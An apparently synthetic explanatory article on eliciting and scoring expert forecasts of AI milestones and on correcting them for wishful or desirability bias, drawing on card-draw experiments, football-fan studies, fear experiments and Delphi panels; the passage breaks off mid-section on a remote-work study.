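# Expert forecasts of when AI will reach a capability, and how to correct them for wishful bias

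## Dated forecasts, calibration and the ways a wish can enter

Governments and health services planning for artificial intelligence (AI) often ask experts by what year it will be able to do a particular task. Suppose a health ministry asks a family doctor by what year AI will give patients empathic care as well as a doctor does, and she answers "2040". The ministry can use that date to decide, for instance, how many doctors to train. Her answer presumably reflects what she knows about patients and software, but it may also reflect how she feels about a machine taking over that part of her job. Most clinicians asked a similar question in surveys thought AI was unlikely ever to provide such care, and it is hard to say how much distaste influenced their answers.

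"2040" alone is too ambiguous to use as a forecast. AI Impacts, a project that collects predictions about AI, notes that one person may name the year when AI seems more likely than not, and another the year when it seems almost certain. A dated forecast avoids this ambiguity by giving a probability for each year. The doctor might put 10% on the years up to 2030, another 40% on 2031 to 2040, 30% on later years and 20% on never. Her median date is the year by which the running total reaches 50%, which here is 2040. If she had put 60% on never, she would have no median date, and a panel organiser who averaged only the years that people wrote down would leave out her answer.

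A questioner can get a median directly by asking for the date that the event is equally likely to fall before or after, as Falconer, Frank and colleagues describe in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2022). Others fix a year and ask how likely the event is to happen by then. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues used both formats when they surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

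The whole spread of a forecast matters because the median alone can hide a chance of a much later date. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 21 people answered the question *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024). A large language model (LLM) is the kind of AI behind chatbots, and the Olympiad is a yearly contest for school pupils. The forecasters' combined median date was 1 December 2025. They gave a 25% chance of gold by 27 June 2025, a 75% chance by 13 September 2026, and a 9.6% chance that it would come after the start of 2030, more than four years after the median.

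The milestone in the doctor's question is still vague because it doesn't specify which doctor is the standard or who judges. Resolution criteria are rules, written in advance, that determine whether and on what day AI has reached the milestone. One rule might require that patients in a blinded trial rate the AI's consultations as at least as caring as those of practising doctors. Another might require that the machine feel something for the patient, which no such trial could establish. The doctor could consistently answer "2027" under the first rule and "never" under the second.

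The wording of a question also changes the forecast date for less dramatic milestones. The page for Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize be won?* (2023) showed two other forecasts of Olympiad gold, 10 January 2026 for a publicly available LLM and 21 June 2026 for an open-source AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger effect of the same kind for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Forecasting sites need a rule that someone can check, so they pick narrower targets, which are easier to reach. That probably makes their dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. Two panels' forecasts can therefore differ by years even if neither panel is biased.

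### Calibration and scores

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so checking it requires many forecasts. Suppose the doctor makes ten forecasts on different matters, each at 70%. If seven of the events happen, she is calibrated at that level. If only four happen, the events she considered 70% likely occurred 40% of the time. Luck also affects the result. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would see exactly seven events only about 27% of the time, and four or fewer about 5% of the time. These figures assume that the events are independent. AI milestones often are not, since one better model can bring several within reach at once, and ten linked outcomes provide less information than ten independent ones.

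The usual summary of such a record is the Brier score. For a yes/no event it is

Brier score = (p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% costs (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better. Glenn Brier proposed the measure in 1950, and as *Classifier Calibration* (2021) recounts, the aim was to keep forecasters honest. His original version adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes, which doubles every number, and *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) still writes it that way. A 0.18 in one paper may be a 0.09 in another.

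The scoring rule rewards honesty because it is strictly proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) defines this to mean that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability she actually believes. If the doctor believes 70% and reports 70%, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 90% instead, it rises to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

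A good score takes more than calibration. If half the milestones on a list arrive on time, a forecaster who says 50% for every one is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which ones will be on time. *Calibeating* (2022) splits the score into a calibration part and a "refinement" part, which depends on how well the forecaster sorts likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose again that the doctor makes ten forecasts at 70%, but only five of the events happen. Her average Brier score is 0.29. The calibration part is 0.04, the squared gap between her 70% and the 50% of events that happened, and changing her forecasts to 50% could remove it. The refinement part, 0.25, would remain because she gave the same number to events that happened and events that did not.

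The logarithmic score is the main alternative:

Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

A 70% forecast gets a logarithmic penalty of −ln(0.7) = 0.36 if the event happens and −ln(0.3) = 1.20 if it does not. The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most at the extremes. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 10% and another gave it 1%, their Brier penalties are close, at 0.81 and 0.98, but their logarithmic penalties are 2.30 and 4.61. For a forecaster who said 0%, the Brier penalty is 1 and the logarithmic penalty is infinite, as *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) notes. Her average logarithmic penalty would then stay infinite, however accurate her later forecasts were. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests the Brier score for settings where overconfidence is less dangerous.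 The choice of score matters a good deal for a question like the one about empathy, because some people will answer that it is impossible.

A score for forecast dates should also penalize being ten years out more than being one year out. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* (Zellner, Abbas and colleagues, 2021) lists the ranked probability score among the most common rules that allow for distance. It applies the Brier penalty to the question "had it happened by the end of this year?" for each year and adds up the results. Suppose a milestone arrives in 2027 and two forecasters both gave that year 40%. The one who put the remaining 60% on 2028 gets a penalty of 0.36. The one who put it on 2030 gets 1.08, because she also gave only a 40% chance that it would arrive by the end of 2028 or by the end of 2029.

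A single milestone cannot show whether an expert is calibrated. If the doctor gives 70% to empathic AI by 2045 and it arrives, a colleague who said 95% will have the better score, yet 70% may have been the right number on the evidence they had. Checking the same milestone year by year adds little, because all the yearly questions depend on one event. *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*, a Metaculus question by the user qumeric (2022), asked about the programming counterpart of the mathematics contest. The forecasters' date was 28 November 2025, and the question resolved to 3 February 2025, almost ten months earlier. Events should arrive before a calibrated forecaster's median date half the time, so this result alone does not show that the forecast was poor. For AGI there is not even one result to check. Sarma and colleagues add that a good record on short, well-specified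 questions does not guarantee a good one on long, fuzzy questions, such as when AI will provide empathic care.

### Wishful bias and its look-alikes

Wishful bias, which psychologists also call desirability bias, is a shift of a forecast towards what the forecaster wants to happen. In *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, Krizan and Windschitl (2007) use the term only when the desire itself causes the shift. A forecaster with this bias would give a different year if she had the same evidence but the opposite hopes.

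A match between hopes and forecasts therefore doesn't show that the hopes shaped the forecasts. In the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that Roosevelt would win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted Hoover. Wishful thinking may explain this, but hearing good things about a candidate could also have led voters both to like him and to rate his chances highly, and some people come to favour the side they expect to win. Likewise, a doctor who has watched her patients take to a chatbot may both welcome empathic AI and expect it soon because of what she has seen, without her wish affecting her forecast. Krizan and Windschitl (2009), in *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, add that to rule out this explanation a researcher must control for what people know as well as how much they know, which is very difficult.

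Wishful bias is harder to identify when forecasters can influence the outcome. A runner who badly wants to win trains harder, so she is right to rate her chances higher. Krizan and Windschitl therefore consider only events outside the forecaster's control. The head of an AI laboratory who wants to reach a milestone can spend money on it, so an early date they forecast may be partly a plan.

Krizan and Windschitl divide forecasting into searching for evidence, evaluating it and forming a response, and a wish could bias any of these stages. In *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, participants stopped gathering data earlier when they believed that the answer was the one they wanted. In *The Heart Trumps the Head*, Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017) showed 900 people evidence about who would win the 2016 American election. Participants revised their beliefs more when the evidence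 favoured the outcome they wanted, whether or not it fitted what they already believed. A forecaster who has searched for and evaluated evidence fairly can still shift the year she reports towards the one she wants. In 2007 Krizan and Windschitl found very little research that tested such effects directly in forecasts, so their scheme is better used as a list of places to check for bias than as a settled account.

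Forecasts can also skew early for reasons unrelated to wishing. People who expect AI to move fast are more likely to go into AI, so a panel of AI researchers may lean early even if no member's forecast depends on her hopes. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that, in a dataset of past predictions, the median AGI researcher gave dates about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. AI Impacts concedes that real expertise could also explain the gap, and so could wishful thinking. Selection also affects which forecasts get published. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* imagines ten authors who write books about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade. Only those who expect it before 2050 mention it, so anyone who collects predictions from the books finds only the early ones.

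Experts may also give a different date in public from the one they privately believe, depending on who is listening. Krizan and Windschitl cite work in which people gave optimistic estimates of when they would finish a task in order to make a good impression. A doctor may tell a medical association that machines will never comfort the sick, because her colleagues approve of that answer, but name a year at a technology conference, even though her wishes haven't changed. An anonymous questionnaire removes some of the pressure to please an audience without changing what the expert wishes for, so comparing anonymous and public answers is one way for an analyst to separate the two influences.

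Financial stakes give people stronger reasons to misstate their forecasts. Sarma and colleagues warn that people with stakes in AI companies may try to move the prices in prediction markets, where traders bet on events, to influence public views about timelines. Prices are easiest to move where few people trade. If an executive tells investors "2028" while privately planning for 2035, a correction for wishful bias would start from a number she never believed. Zellner and colleagues report that forecasters who compete to be the most accurate also have an incentive not to give their true opinion. If the prize goes to the single best score, an honest number that everyone else has also given will rarely win outright, so forecasters have a reason to give a different one. Strictly proper scoring rules encourage honesty only among forecasters who want a good expected score rather than first place.

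Overconfidence here means giving too narrow a range, which doesn't in itself make forecasts too early or too late. Falconer and colleagues cite a finding that when experts gave ranges they were 95% sure of, as few as 65% of those ranges contained the true value. A doctor who is 95% sure that a milestone will come between 2038 and 2042 is probably overconfident, whether it comes in 2030 or 2060 and whether or not she wants it. Overconfidence and wishful bias can be told apart over many forecasts, because overconfident people miss in both directions, while wishful people predict the milestones they want too early and those they don't want too late.

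### Dislike, denial and fear

That last pattern means the bias can work in both directions. *Not by desire alone* defines it as an upward distortion of the likelihood of a desired event and, less often, a downward distortion for an undesired one. A developer who wants a machine that comforts patients may say 2028 when the evidence supports 2035, and a doctor who dislikes the idea may say 2060 or call it impossible. The computing pioneer Alan Turing listed the doctor's attitude among the objections to thinking machines and called it "Heads in the sand". University of St Andrews' *Objections and Responses* summarizes it as "I don't like the idea so I will ignore it". An answer of "impossible" is also hard to check, because events can prove it wrong but never right.

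Dislike can also make a forecast date earlier. Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, ran four studies of people with a stake in an outcome. Having a stake is arousing, and people mistook that arousal for a sign that the event was likely, whether or not they wanted it to happen. Vosgerau concluded that pessimism might be as common as optimism. Krizan and Windschitl describe other reasons for pessimism. Bad news tends to weigh more than good news, and people brace for a loss. Students short of money, for example, were more pessimistic about getting an extra university bill than better-off students were. A doctor who fears for her job could date the machine too early for reasons like these.

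It is unclear how often fear leads to denial and how often to alarm. Engelmann et al. point out in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* that laboratory studies have mostly dealt with outcomes people want, while field studies have usually dealt with outcomes they dread. They ask whether wishful thinking is more common when people are anxious about a loss. Two doctors who dread the same machine could answer "2029" and "never", and a panel organiser who had recorded only their dislike would not know whether to move each forecast earlier or later.

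## Experiments on whether wanting an outcome changes its forecast

A survey cannot show whether a doctor's dislike of empathic machines changed her forecast of when they will arrive, because something else may have caused both. An experimenter can avoid this problem by giving people a reason to want an outcome. For example, a researcher could toss a coin for each participant. Those who get heads win $5 if a red card turns up, and those who get tails lose $5 if it does. The two groups should be alike, on average, in what they know and how cheerful they are, so if the first group expects red more often, the money is the reason.

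Krizan and Windschitl found only 17 research reports of experiments that manipulated how desirable an outcome was when participants couldn't control it. Comparisons of people's existing hopes and expectations, like the one from the 1932 election, are much more common.

### Marked cards

Probably the oldest design uses packs of cards. In 1951 the psychologist Marks showed children five pairs of packs. Both packs in a pair held the same share of picture cards, which was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Children won a point for drawing a picture from one pack and lost a point for drawing one from the other. Marks told them the shares and, before each draw, asked whether they expected a picture, adding that she wanted "what you really believe will happen". An unbiased child would answer the same way for both packs in a pair. In the 10% packs, almost half the children expected a picture when it would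 win them a point, and none did when it would lose them one.

Irwin repeated the procedure with undergraduates in 1953 and got a much smaller effect. Across all the packs, 61% expected a marked card when it would win points and 48% when it would lose them. Researchers often express such a gap as an odds ratio. The odds of expecting a marked card were 61 to 39, or 1.56, when it would win points and 48 to 52, or 0.92, when it would lose them. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of about 1.7, where 1 would mean that the wish made no difference. For Marks's children the ratio was 15.9. The design is still in use. In *Against The Odds*, Morgan (2025) gave ten-card decks to adults and to children aged four and five, and both groups tended to predict outcomes that were desirable but unlikely.

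Rotter objected in 1954 that the points might change only what people say, since a participant who loses nothing by a wrong answer has no need to separate what she expects from what she hopes. Later researchers therefore urged participants to be accurate, or paid them for accuracy, and the effect remained. Krizan and Windschitl put the odds ratio at 2.09 with such incentives and 2.31 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. People who picked their own cards might also have felt some control over the draw. Budescu and Bruderman had the experimenter pick for some participants, and in two of their three experiments this made no difference to the predictions.

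### Predictions shift more than probabilities

Krizan and Windschitl pooled the experiments and found that the size of the effect depended heavily on what researchers had asked participants. For probabilities, they measured the effect with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A g of 0 means no effect, and 0.2 is small by convention.

| Event | What participants gave | Effect of wanting it | Samples | People |
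|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | Yes-or-no prediction | Odds ratio 2.26 | 12 | 841 |
| Games of chance | Probability or confidence | g = 0.01 | 9 | 286 |
| Contests and similar events | Probability | g = 0.20 | 5 | 409 |

The top row leaves out Marks's children, whose result was an outlier. Wanting a card made people more likely to predict drawing it, but on average it hardly changed the probability they gave. This may be partly because participants who know that half the cards are marked can answer "50%" whatever they hope for. A yes-or-no prediction from the same deck has no right answer, so the prize can sway their choice. The effect on predictions was largest for these evenly split decks, with an odds ratio of 4.26 against 2.55 for decks with 10% marked cards, although the differences between decks were not statistically significant.

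Price and Marquez have proposed an explanation in which nobody's beliefs change. Suppose a player thinks she has a 40% chance of drawing a picture from each of two packs, and she wants a picture from the first but not from the second. If she says "yes" to a picture she wants whenever its chance is above 30%, but to one she doesn't want only when its chance is above 60%, she will predict a picture from the first pack and not from the second. Her predictions look wishful even though her probabilities are accurate. Park, Windschitl and colleagues, in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments* (2023), extended the evidence that predictions are more biased than likelihood judgments. They think that being asked for a prediction has different connotations from being asked for a likelihood.

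The gap between likelihood judgments and predictions matters to a ministry that wants dates. A doctor who gives the probability of empathic AI by 2040 is judging likelihood, but one who has to name a single year is doing something closer to predicting. Even the most likely year may have only a 5% chance. *Prediction that conflicts with judgment* reports that when the most likely outcome is still improbable, people find the result hard to foresee and tend to follow a gut feeling or choose at random. They do this less when advising others than when predicting for themselves, which is mildly encouraging for experts who advise governments. This evidence suggests that asking for the probability by a fixed year is safer than asking for a date. But none of these experiments asked for a date, and a doctor forecasting empathic AI can't calculate the odds as one can with a deck of known composition.

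Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995), in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, provide much of the evidence that wanting an outcome does not change the probability people give it. Their work supplies three of the nine samples behind the figure of 0.01, so the meta-analysis is not an independent check on it. In four experiments, they showed people a two-coloured grid or a jar of beads and asked for the probability of drawing one of the colours. Participants did not give higher probabilities when the colour would win them money than when it would lose them money. They had to judge the mix by eye, so repeating a number they already knew can't explain the lack of bias.

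Bar-Hillel and Budescu then used stories about two contestants, such as parents fighting for custody of a child or firms bidding for a contract. Making one contestant more appealing did not make people think that contestant likelier to win. Promising participants a prize if a particular contestant won had a slight effect, but a prize also draws attention to that contestant, so the effect may not be purely wishful thinking. In a final experiment, participants who would gain from a large weekly move in the Dow Jones share index rated such a move no likelier than did participants who would gain from a small one. The researchers had offered money for accuracy, which may have suppressed a bias.

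They concluded that a wish can affect which evidence comes to mind but doesn't change the probability people infer from a given body of evidence. An experiment by Klein, which Krizan and Windschitl review, suggests that a wish may also change how people interpret a given piece of evidence. Participants would win $15 if a particular person won a ten-round contest at estimating numbers of dots. Those who judged the chances straight away showed no bias, but those who first learned that the contestant they were judging had won the opening round were biased, apparently because they gave that result more weight when it suited them. A forecaster of empathic AI has far more evidence to choose from and interpret than a person looking at a jar of beads, so the null results with beads are weak evidence that her forecast is unbiased.

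### Football fans, experience and money

Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, suspected that laboratory prizes of about $5 were too small to make anyone care much, so they studied fans of teams in American football's National Football League (NFL). Before each week of the 17-week 2008 season, fans predicted the winner and margin of every game. They could earn up to $3.50 a week, minus 25 cents for each point of average error in their margins, and a website showed everyone's earnings. The main analysis covers the 386 fans who answered at least 14 of the weekly surveys.

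Every week, at least 60% of the time, fans picked their favourite team to win, although on average these teams won exactly half their games. They picked other teams about 50% of the time. Overall, fans were 19 percentage points more likely to pick a team if it was their favourite. The gap was still 16 points after the researchers allowed for bookmakers' expected margins, team strength and the fan's familiarity with the teams.

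The bias was as strong after four months as after four weeks, so experience did not remove it. The fans did get better at telling which games their team would win. The correlation between their predictions and their team's results rose during the season, but they still predicted too many wins.

The bias was largest for close games. When bookmakers gave a team a 50% chance of winning, its fans predicted a win about 70% of the time. These were yes-or-no predictions, so the typical fan would not necessarily have put her team's chances at 70%, and the card experiments give reason to expect a different number.

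Researchers cannot randomly assign lifelong loyalty to a team, so the study is weaker evidence of causation than the card experiments, even though the wishes in it are much stronger. Its best evidence on this point comes from the half of the sample who also rated each week how much they wanted their team to win. The more they wanted a win, the more often they predicted one.

Fans might pick their own team out of loyalty without believing it will win. Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real?*, tested this by offering each of 770 fans either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting one game. About half had to predict their favourite team's game, and the rest predicted a game that involved neither their favourite nor their least favourite team. Among fans predicting their favourite team's game, 81% picked that team when offered $5 and 76% did when offered $50, a difference small enough to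 be due to chance.

About 319 of these 407 fans picked their own team. Some had good reason to, since 222 of the 407 supported the team that the bookmakers thought stronger. But even if all 222 picked their own team, at least 97 of the 185 fans of weaker teams must have done so too. A well-informed, unbiased forecaster would have picked none of the weaker teams.

Simmons and Massey also separately analyzed 313 "true believers", who said that they were extremely motivated to be accurate and genuinely believed their prediction. The bias was smaller in this group but still large, with an odds ratio of 3.27, compared with 4.80 for all participants. The optimism therefore probably came partly from loyalty but mostly from belief. Payment for accuracy is often proposed as a remedy for wishful forecasts, but increasing it tenfold did little to reduce the bias here.

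### Dread and the vagueness of the evidence

Wanting an outcome can also mean fearing the alternative, as a doctor may fear losing her work. Engelmann et al. studied fear in five experiments with 1,714 people. In most of them, a pattern flashed on a screen and the participant had to say, for instance, whether it tilted left or right. One tilt meant that an electric shock or a loss of money would follow with a probability of one third. The participant's answer had no effect on the shock or loss, and correct answers could earn a bonus, so the best strategy was to report the pattern accurately. The researchers varied which tilt carried the threat. If people recognise the same tilt less accurately when it is threatening, they are seeing what they would rather see.

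Participants identified threatening patterns less accurately than harmless ones in all four experiments that tested this directly, averaging 69.8% against 78.1%. The gap was about 4 percentage points with shocks and reached about 17 in one of the experiments with money. Dread led to denial more than to alarm in these tasks, but participants were judging a pattern already on the screen, not an event years away.

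Engelmann et al. model this as a trade-off between feeling better and being right:

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Here W is the amount of wishful thinking, σ is how much the person suffers from anticipation, q is the chance of harm after a threatening pattern, Z is how bad the harm is, M is the payment for accuracy, and λ is how hard it is to fool oneself, which is lower when the evidence is vague. The model therefore predicts more wishful thinking when the harm is worse or the evidence vaguer, and less when the payment for accuracy is larger.

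In all four experiments, the bias was larger when the evidence was vaguer, as the model predicted. With shocks, for example, the gap was about 2 points for the easiest patterns and 8 for the hardest. The model's other predictions had less support. Larger losses made people more anxious but didn't significantly increase the bias. Raising the accuracy bonus, by as much as 200 times, had no effect in three of the experiments. In the fourth, participants had up to 40 seconds to work out whether most of 100 dots were blue or red, and a larger bonus reduced the bias among those who worked harder and became more accurate in response. Paying for accuracy seems to help when effort can produce better evidence. It would probably help less with a question about 2040, because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet.

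In their last experiment, with 600 people, Engelmann et al. presented the money as either a possible loss or a possible gain. People showed wishful thinking only when it was presented as a loss. When it was presented as a gain, they were, if anything, pessimistic. Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez had also found pessimism in 2022 when they tried to replicate an earlier experiment that had reported wishful thinking. These results suggest that fear could distort a doctor's forecast more than hope distorts a developer's. This conclusion calls for caution, though, because the football fans had strong hopes and were also strongly biased.

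### How a wish might move a date

Krizan and Windschitl describe nine ways in which a desire could alter a forecast. Those most relevant to distant milestones affect how people search for evidence, how strictly they judge it and whether they brace for bad news. Apart from these nine, they suggest that people who are unsure may simply guess in the direction of what they want.

People who want an outcome may search selectively for evidence. Someone who wants Jane to win a game may ask whether she has won such games before but never ask about her opponent. Similarly, a developer may look for patients who felt comforted by a chatbot, while a doctor may look for patients a chatbot failed. The bias should be larger for broad questions about the distant future, because there is more evidence to select from. But it may not always favour the wish. In one of Krizan and Windschitl's experiments, participants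 earned more if their teammate won a trivia contest. They were too optimistic about the teammate's chances in easy categories and too pessimistic in hard ones such as baroque music. They seem to have thought mostly about the teammate and overlooked that the same questions would be easy or hard for the opponent too. A forecaster who thinks constantly about a milestone she wants might likewise dwell on its obstacles and predict too late a date.

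People may also set a lower bar for evidence they like. The psychologist Gilovich describes them as asking "Can I believe this?" of welcome claims and "Must I believe this?" of unwelcome ones. When Ditto and Lopez tested people for an invented enzyme deficiency, those who thought it was bad for them took longer to accept that their test was complete and were more likely to repeat it. Vague milestones leave the most room for this bias. If nobody has defined empathic care, a doctor who doesn't want AI to provide it can dismiss each new trial as measuring something else, while a developer who does can accept the first good result. Precise resolution criteria should reduce the bias.

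People can guess that the outcome they want will happen without distorting the evidence. A person who cannot decide between two answers picks the one she prefers, which would explain why the effects were strongest for evenly split decks and close games. A forecaster with little evidence about the 2040s is in a similar position. This kind of bias should be large when she must name a single year or answer yes or no, and much smaller when she can spread her probability over many years.

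Bracing for bad news makes forecasts less optimistic, and people do it more as the news gets closer. Gilovich and colleagues similarly found that people became less overoptimistic about their performance on a task as the task approached. A developer waiting for next month's test results might brace, but would have little reason to do so for a milestone in 2050. Long-range, vague questions therefore seem to favour the mechanisms that produce wishful forecasts and weaken the one that restrains them, though for AI dates this remains a prediction from theory.

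### From card players to AI experts

Most of the participants were children, students, sports fans or people recruited online, but knowing a subject well may not protect a forecaster from wishful bias. Pacific Standard's *Hope, the Quintessential Sports Fan Emotion* describes a study in which 1,116 NFL fans predicted how many games their favourite team would win in a season. Their forecasts averaged 9.6 wins per team, although the league's schedule allows an average of only 8. ESPN reporters assigned to individual teams were also overoptimistic. These reporters are perhaps comparable to AI researchers forecasting progress in their own subfield, although close attention to one team could inflate a forecast even if the reporter doesn't want that team to win. Panels of experts who rate both the likelihood and the desirability of outcomes show a similar link between the two, but the experts'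 preferences were not assigned experimentally, so the link doesn't establish that wanting an outcome changed their forecasts.

A bigger difference between these experiments and AI forecasting is the delay before the outcome is known. Participants learned the outcome within seconds in the card games, within days for single football games and within months for a season. Krizan and Windschitl argue that people curb their wishful thinking when they know their answers will be checked against what happens, but an expert who forecasts 2055 may have retired by then. The fans' bias also persisted through a season of weekly results, so an AI expert who sees a handful of milestones resolve in a decade is unlikely to lose hers through experience alone. The experiments also excluded outcomes that participants could influence, whereas many AI researchers can help bring about the milestones they forecast.

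The size of the effect doesn't carry over to forecasts of dates, because a given shift in probability doesn't correspond to a fixed number of years. For example, the doctor gave 10% to the years up to 2030, 40% to 2031 to 2040, 30% to later years and 20% to never. Suppose this forecast is unbiased and the later 30% is spread evenly over 2041 to 2070. If hope added ten points to her running total for every year, her median date would move from 2040 to 2038, whereas if dislike took ten points away, it would move to 2050.

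## Delphi panels that record both likelihood and desirability

Experimenters cannot randomly assign what experts want, such as whether a doctor will want empathic machines. For experts, the closest evidence comes from panels whose members rate how likely each possible development is (a likelihood rating) and how good or bad it would be (a value rating, which foresight researchers usually call desirability). Many of these are Delphi panels, in which experts answer anonymously in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

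### How a panel works

Suppose a health ministry sets up a Delphi panel on AI in medicine. Its staff interview a few specialists and write short statements about the future, called projections, such as "By 2040, AI gives patients empathic care as well as a doctor does". Panellists rate every projection and can add their reasons. The staff then send everyone the average ratings and the comments. A doctor on the panel who gave this projection a 20% chance might see that the average was 45% and read about a trial she had missed. She can then change her answer or keep it. Because answers are anonymous, she can disagree with a famous professor or change her mind without embarrassment.

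Rounds are supposed to continue until the answers are fairly stable, but *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001) notes that organisers seldom go beyond one or two repetitions. They also often ask for a single number, such as a median date. Technology forecasting was an early use of the method. Cuhls, who has studied its history, traces this use to surveys by Helmer, Dalkey and Gordon in the early 1960s. Japan later began running a Delphi survey on science and technology every five years.

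Newer software can replace the rounds with continuous feedback, showing panellists the group's results as soon as they submit their own answers. Panellists then respond to slightly different data depending on when they join, as i2Insights' *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis* (2026) points out. Continuous feedback saves time, but makes it harder to measure how much the feedback changed people's forecasts.

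According to Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys*, panellists traditionally rate a projection's probability, its desirability and the impact it would have if it happened. Organisers mostly want these ratings for planning. Mangelkramer (2024), in *Options for making responsive future strategy to foster sustainability transitions*, asked 21 experts on German farming and food to rate 15 projections, then picked out three for which desirability and probability diverged. A desirable but improbable development may be an opportunity that someone could still realise, and an undesirable but probable one is a threat to prepare for.

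Some Delphi panels don't ask about desirability. *A look into the future of blockchain technology* left it out to shorten the questionnaire and keep people from dropping out, and even then only 28 of the 50 invited experts completed both rounds. Without desirability ratings, nobody can later check whether the panel's forecasts correlated with its hopes.

### Six panels with the same pattern

Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011), in *Desirability bias in foresight*, made that check on data from six Delphi studies. Panellists gave higher probabilities to projections they wanted than to neutral ones, and lower probabilities to projections they did not want. This suggests that hope and dislike each play a part, because if only hope mattered, the unwanted projections would have received similar probabilities to the neutral ones.

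The result is surprising because Delphi panellists give probabilities, and in the card experiments wanting an outcome changed yes-or-no predictions but hardly changed probabilities. Wishes may have more influence when the question is broad and the evidence is vague, or something other than a wish may have produced the pattern. For example, panellists might have been able to bring about the things they wanted. However, a commenter who appears to be Ecken wrote on the futurist Andy Hines's blog, AndyHinesight, that the events were not under the panellists' personal control, which would rule out this explanation.

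The link between how desirable panellists found a projection and how likely they rated it weakened over successive rounds, though it did not always disappear. Feedback may have corrected some of the bias, but the link would also weaken if panellists simply moved towards the average. If an enthusiast gives a projection 70% and a sceptic gives it 30%, and each moves halfway towards the average of 50% after seeing it, they end up at 60% and 40%. The gap between them has halved, but the average, which is the number the ministry will read, is still 50%. If most of the panel are enthusiasts, convergence mainly pulls the few sceptics towards a figure that may be wishful.

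In *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies*, Winkler and Moser (2016) treat wishful bias as a problem of panellists' initial estimates. For the revision stage, they discuss the bandwagon effect, in which people join the majority, and belief perseverance, in which they cling to their original view. Neither effect would remove a wish that the whole panel shares. Ecken and colleagues similarly warn that decisions based on a Delphi study may suffer if the experts share a strong desire.

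### Adjusting the probabilities afterwards

Ecken and colleagues also proposed a procedure for identifying and measuring the bias once a panel has finished. The analyst pairs each panellist's probability for each projection with that person's desirability rating, then uses the relationship between the two to derive an adjusted probability for each projection. They intended the adjusted probabilities to complement the panel's original forecasts. Readers can compare the two sets to see which projections would change most if the link with desirability were a bias.

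Beiderbeck and colleagues used this procedure in a 2020 study, in which 110 experts forecast how COVID-19 would affect European football. They found that restructuring the data took a lot of effort and recommended something simpler. One option is to partial out desirability by estimating how much the stated probability rises with each step on the desirability scale, then subtracting that effect. The other is to leave the forecasts alone and report the correlation between desirability and probability, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.

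Beiderbeck's dissertation, *Preparing for a Disruptive Future* (2023), reports the football results. For seven of the projections, the panel estimated the probability of something happening by the end of 2022. Estimated probability correlated positively with desirability in all seven, and four of the correlations were statistically significant. They ranged from 0.05, for bankruptcies among lower-league clubs, to 0.60, for players training individually at a distance. The adjustment changed some of the average probabilities but did not bring the panel to consensus on any further projection. Beiderbeck thought the short horizon might explain this, since Winkler and Moser had reported that the bias is generally larger over longer horizons.

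For the other eight projections, panellists gave a date or chose "later than 2024" or "never". On four of them, the people who answered "never" wanted the development significantly less than everyone else did. Among those who named a date up to the end of 2024, desirability was significantly correlated with the date on four projections, positively on two and negatively on two. Desirability was therefore related to whether people expected something to happen at all, but not consistently to when. Some of these groups were small (the comparison of dates for a salary cap involved only 31 people), so the analysis could have missed a modest effect on dates. A ministry that collects dates for empathic AI should keep the "never" answers and examine them closely when it checks for bias.

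A much larger survey also found that desirability had no consistent effect on dates. Cuhls, Dragomir and colleagues (2022), in *Probability and desirability of future developments*, analysed a Delphi study that helped the European Union plan its research funding. Participants estimated when each development would happen and chose arguments to support their estimates. They did not give earlier dates to developments that attracted more votes for desirability arguments, though votes for feasibility arguments were associated with the dates. Cuhls and colleagues called the absence of a consistent bias surprising but encouraging. However, votes for arguments are a rough measure of what people want, because someone who wants a development may choose only feasibility arguments, which seem more respectable.

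### Working from home in 2030

A study of remote work illustrates how hard it is to interpret a correlation between desirability and probability. In *What will mobile and virtual work look like in the future?*, Kauffeld, Tartler and colleagues (2022) asked 460 people open questions about the risks and opportunities of the pandemic, and settled on 35 scenarios after six workshops. In March 2021, 108 people who worked at least partly from home rated how desirable each scenario was (from −3 to 3), how common it already was, and how common they expected it to be in 2030. The participants rated the scenarios only once, so they had no chance to revise their ratings after feedback.

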